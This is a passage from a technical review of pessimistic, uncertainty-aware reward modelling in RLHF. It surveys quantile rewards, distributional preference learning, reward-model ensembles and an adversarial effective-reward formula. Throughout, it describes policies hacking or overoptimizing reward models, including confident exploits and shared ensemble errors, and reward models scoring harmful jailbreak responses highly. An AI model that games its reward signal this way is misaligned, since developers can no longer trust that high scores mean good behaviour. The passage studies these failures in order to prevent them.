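To anchor the scale, the researchers added the labels good, normal and bad for ratings of 7–9, 4–6 and 1–3. They grouped the ratings into these three levels and measured the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy on RewardBench. The gap was 26.7% for the untrained 32-billion-parameter model, 10.6% after training on preferences and 5.2% with the quality labels. A low quantile is of little use without this kind of calibration, although three broad levels are a lenient test of it.

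In use, the model's score is the average rating, which treats the nine categories as equally spaced. Using the most probable rating instead lowered benchmark results by 8.7% to 17.5%, mainly because it produced ties. The paper suggests subtracting a penalty for uncertainty from the average, but it doesn't test this or train any policies.

### Hidden context and jailbreaks

An early use of low quantiles in RLHF dealt with disagreement. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studied "hidden context", which is anything that affects people's judgements but is missing from the reward model's input. Examples include the rater's income and whether the instructions asked for the more helpful response or the less harmful one.

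"Distributional Preference Learning: Understanding and Accounting for Hidden Context in RLHF" proves two results about preferences that depend on hidden context, meaning information missing from the data, such as who the annotator is. First, with unlimited comparisons between random pairs, a Bradley–Terry model ranks responses by Borda count, the average probability of being preferred to another response. Apart from ties, this equals the response's average percentile rank across contexts, so the ranking depends on the order of each person's preferences but not their strength. Second, no method that uses only the outcomes of comparisons can always recover the ranking by average utility.

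Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. Suppose that mentioning the grant lowers utility by 1 point for 80% of users and raises it by 20 points for the other 20%. Average utility then rises by 3.2 points, but a Bradley–Terry model would learn to score responses higher when they leave the grant out.

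A low quantile across users doesn't reliably fix this. If leaving out the grant gives everyone 0, and mentioning it gives low-income students 20 and the other 80% of users −1, then the 0.1-quantiles are 0 and −1, which favors leaving it out. But we could describe the same preferences by saying that leaving it out gives low-income students −20 and everyone else 0, while mentioning it gives them 0 and everyone else −1. The 0.1-quantiles are then −20 and −1, which favors mentioning it. A developer can't learn from pairwise choices how levels of satisfaction compare between people, as a quantile across people requires, or how the sizes of their gains compare, as averaging utilities requires.

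Distributional preference learning fits a distribution of utilities to each response. One version assumes a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and gives response a a probability of

Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²))

of beating response b, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The other version assigns probabilities to evenly spaced utility values. Neither is meant to measure ignorance.

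Siththaranjan and colleagues tested both on HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which raters judged half of the response pairs for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. The models had no information about which criterion the raters had used. For each of a set of jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, the researchers then paired a safe response with a harmful one. The jailbreak rate is how often the reward model scored the harmful response higher. Helpfulness accuracy is how often its scores matched the raters' preferences on ordinary prompts.

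| Reward model | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal version, mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal version, 0.01-quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Evenly spaced version, mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Evenly spaced version, 0.01-quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

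The low quantile helped because a harmful but informative answer scores well on one question and badly on the other, and the low quantile depends mainly on the worse score. With the evenly spaced version, it cut the jailbreak rate by more than half without reducing helpfulness accuracy. However, these results come from choices between two prepared responses. The researchers didn't train a chatbot on the quantile, so the experiment doesn't show what a policy would find by searching for responses with a high 0.01-quantile.

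Dorka trained two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on HH-RLHF prompts, one to maximize the mean of a distributional reward and the other to maximize the expected value of −e^(−λr), where λ sets how heavily low rewards count. The second objective is an expected utility rather than a quantile, so it depends on the spacing between reward values. The copy trained on it ended with higher 0.05- to 0.25-quantiles of reward and about the same mean. But the same reward model supplied the training signal and scored the results, so the experiment shows only that training raised the measured lower tail, not that people would have found fewer terrible answers or that the policy hacked the reward less.

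### Tests with a separate measure of quality

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used a reward model with 7 billion parameters as an independent standard of true reward, and labeled the training data for much smaller reward models with it. Each ensemble had five of these smaller models, trained on the same 46,000 prompts and differing only in their random starting values and the order of the data. In some runs, the researchers reversed 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement.

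They then selected the best of up to 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. Compared with a single reward model, ensembles of 44-million-parameter models improved the final true score by about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, the true score eventually fell when they selected by the ensemble's mean, but not when they selected by its lowest score or by its mean minus half the variance. When they trained policies with PPO, the latter two rules reduced overoptimization, but preventing it also took a small KL penalty (β = 0.01). A single reward model needed β = 0.2, which noticeably lowered performance.

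This is good evidence that pessimism helps against random errors. The labels were reversed at random, so different members could make different mistakes about them. But raters who consistently overrate flattery would be a harder test.

A reward model can also be pessimistic without an explicit reward distribution. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) repeatedly sampled 64 responses, found the one their reward model scored highest, and adjusted the model to lower that response's score relative to a reference response. The model also had to fit the original preference data, so a response should keep a high score only if the data support it.

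They trained 1-billion-parameter models to summarize Reddit posts, and a separate 32-billion-parameter language model compared the models' summaries with human summaries. When they selected the best of 64 responses, the pessimistic model raised the win rate from 32.0% to 39.2%. The table shows the win rates after PPO training.

| Reward model | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
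| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 40.8% |

Pessimism prevented a collapse even without a KL penalty. The resulting policy had a KL divergence of 114 from the reference policy, compared with about 10 for the penalized policies, so a policy can move far from the reference without hacking the reward. But its win rate was only 0.6 percentage points higher than that of a policy trained with an ordinary reward model and a KL penalty, so on this task pessimism was more a substitute for the penalty than an improvement on it. Using both was worse than using either alone, which suggests that the combination was too cautious.

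Ensembles require extra memory and computation, so *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) looked for measures of uncertainty that need less of both. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measured novelty by training a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features for typical responses. The network makes larger errors on unfamiliar responses, so they subtracted a multiple of its error from the reward.

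They sampled up to 512 answers per question from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and checked whether the selected answer was correct. The novelty network was trained only on responses to GSM8K, a set of school math problems. MATH-500 contains harder math problems, and BigBench-Hard covers other kinds of reasoning. Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any number of samples, then the accuracy at 512 samples.

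| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Low novelty alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |
| Reward minus novelty penalty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

The penalty greatly reduced the losses from heavy sampling. But on the two harder sets, the best rule did not use the reward at all, so the results there reflect the poor reward model as much as the merits of the penalty. In one example, the reward model's top choice out of 1,000 was a long, wrong answer that didn't follow the requested format, and the penalty moved it to 996th place. Part of the gain may therefore come from favoring answers in the usual format.

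The versions of the network that reproduced the features most closely gave lower accuracy at 512 samples, probably because they also reproduced the features of unfamiliar responses well, which made those responses harder to detect. Novelty is only a proxy for uncertainty, and the penalized score need not correspond to any particular quantile.

### The pessimistic effective reward

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive several of these rules from one formula. Let p be the distribution of a response's possible rewards. Imagine an adversary who replaces p with another distribution q to make the expected reward as low as possible, but pays η · KL(q ‖ p) for the change. The response's effective reward is the lowest value the adversary can reach:

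min over q of { E_q[r] + η · KL(q ‖ p) }.

To find the minimum, let C = E_p[e^(−r/η)] and define q*(r) = p(r) · e^(−r/η) / C, which shifts probability from high rewards to low ones. Replacing log p(r) with log q*(r) + r/η + log C in the KL term gives

E_q[r] + η · KL(q ‖ p) = η · KL(q ‖ q*) − η log C.

Only the first term on the right depends on q. It is never negative, and it is zero when q = q*. The effective reward is therefore

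r̃ = −η log E_p[e^(−r/η)].

A large η heavily penalizes changes to the distribution, and r̃ is then approximately μ − σ²/(2η), where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of p. This formula is exact when p is normal, which gives the rule of subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean. As η grows, r̃ approaches μ. For an ensemble of K members, r̃ is at least the lowest score and at most η log K above it, so it approaches the lowest score as η shrinks to zero.

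Suppose eight of ten ensemble members score a response 4 and the other two score it 1. The mean is 3.4 and the variance is 1.44.

| η | Effective reward | Mean minus variance/(2η) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.32 | 3.33 |
| 1 | 2.43 | 2.68 |
| 0.5 | 1.80 | 1.96 |
| 0.1 | 1.16 | −3.80 |

At η = 0.1, the variance rule gives −3.80, although no member scored the response below 1. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance rule for small ensembles, because the rest of the distribution's shape is hard to infer from a handful of scores. Even the variance estimate has a typical relative error of about 71% with five members.

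Hahami and colleagues propose setting η equal to β, the weight of the policy's KL penalty, which removes one setting to tune. The resulting variance penalty can be severe. At β = 0.01, the weight that worked for Coste's PPO runs, the rule would subtract 50 times the variance, while the best multiple in those best-of-n tests was 0.5. The two weights also serve different purposes, since β limits how far the policy may move and η expresses how much the developer distrusts the reward model. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that they need not be equal.

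The same paper also gives a derivation in which uncertainty raises the effective reward. If the probability that a response is optimal is proportional to e^(r/β), averaging over the uncertain reward gives an effective reward of β log E_p[e^(r/β)], which is μ + σ²/(2β) for a normal distribution. At β = 1, the odd response from the start would then be worth 6 instead of 2. The penalty therefore comes from assuming an adversary, not from uncertainty alone, and that assumption is reasonable if the policy's search for high scores acts like an adversary.

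The pessimistic effective reward is not ordinally invariant. At η = 1, a response with eight 4s and two 1s scores 2.43, less than a response that every member rates 3. If we relabel the ratings 1 to 5 as 1, 1.5, 2, 4, 5, the first response still scores 2.43 but the unanimous one scores only 2, so the ranking reverses. The 0.1-quantile prefers the unanimous response under both labellings. The effective reward ranks single responses exactly as Dorka's expected exponential utility does with λ = 1/η, though the two can rank policies differently once a developer averages over outputs. The ranking of single responses stops depending on the spacing of the ratings only in the limit where the effective reward becomes the lowest score.

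### Confident, shared and excessive

Scoring responses by a low quantile instead of the mean can increase the advantage of a confident error. Suppose an ensemble's reward estimates have a mean of about 5 and a standard deviation of 0.1 for an exploit, and a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 0.3 for an honest answer. The 0.1-quantiles are 4.87 and 3.62, so the exploit's lead grows from 1 point to about 1.26. Training a policy on a low quantile therefore rewards finding responses whose uncertainty the ensemble underestimates, as well as responses whose reward it overestimates.

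Errors that ensemble members share have the same effect. Suppose each member's error has a standard deviation of 2, and the errors of any two members have a correlation of 0.8. The standard deviation among the members' scores is then only about 0.9, but the average of five members has an error with a standard deviation of 1.83. Even infinitely many members would reduce that only to 1.79. The ensemble's spread therefore reflects only the part of the error that adding members would average away.

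Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles beat single reward models, and that they worked better when the members came from separately pretrained language models than when only the fine-tuning differed. But some kinds of reward hacking survived because all the members made similar errors. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* shows that, in theory, a larger ensemble leads to the policy that is optimal for the true reward if the members' errors average out to zero, but to the policy that is optimal for the biased average if they share a bias. Separate pretraining can make members' errors less alike, but it can't correct a mistake that most raters made, because every member learns from the same ratings.

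Excessive caution is the opposite problem. A new kind of answer may be excellent, but a pessimistic policy avoids it because it is new. If developers collect ratings only for the policy's own answers, nobody rates the new kind, and its reward estimate stays uncertain.

When the uncertainty is due to ignorance, asking for a rating can be better than optimism or pessimism. In the opening example, choosing the familiar response gives an expected reward of 3 and choosing the odd one gives 4. If a person first finds out the odd response's true reward, and the developer uses that response only if its reward is above 3, the expected reward is about 4.4. The low quantile helps the developer choose when no such check is possible, and the spread shows which responses are most worth checking. For the crude joke that divides its audience, another rating would not resolve the disagreement, and the developer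 would still have to decide whose opinion should count.
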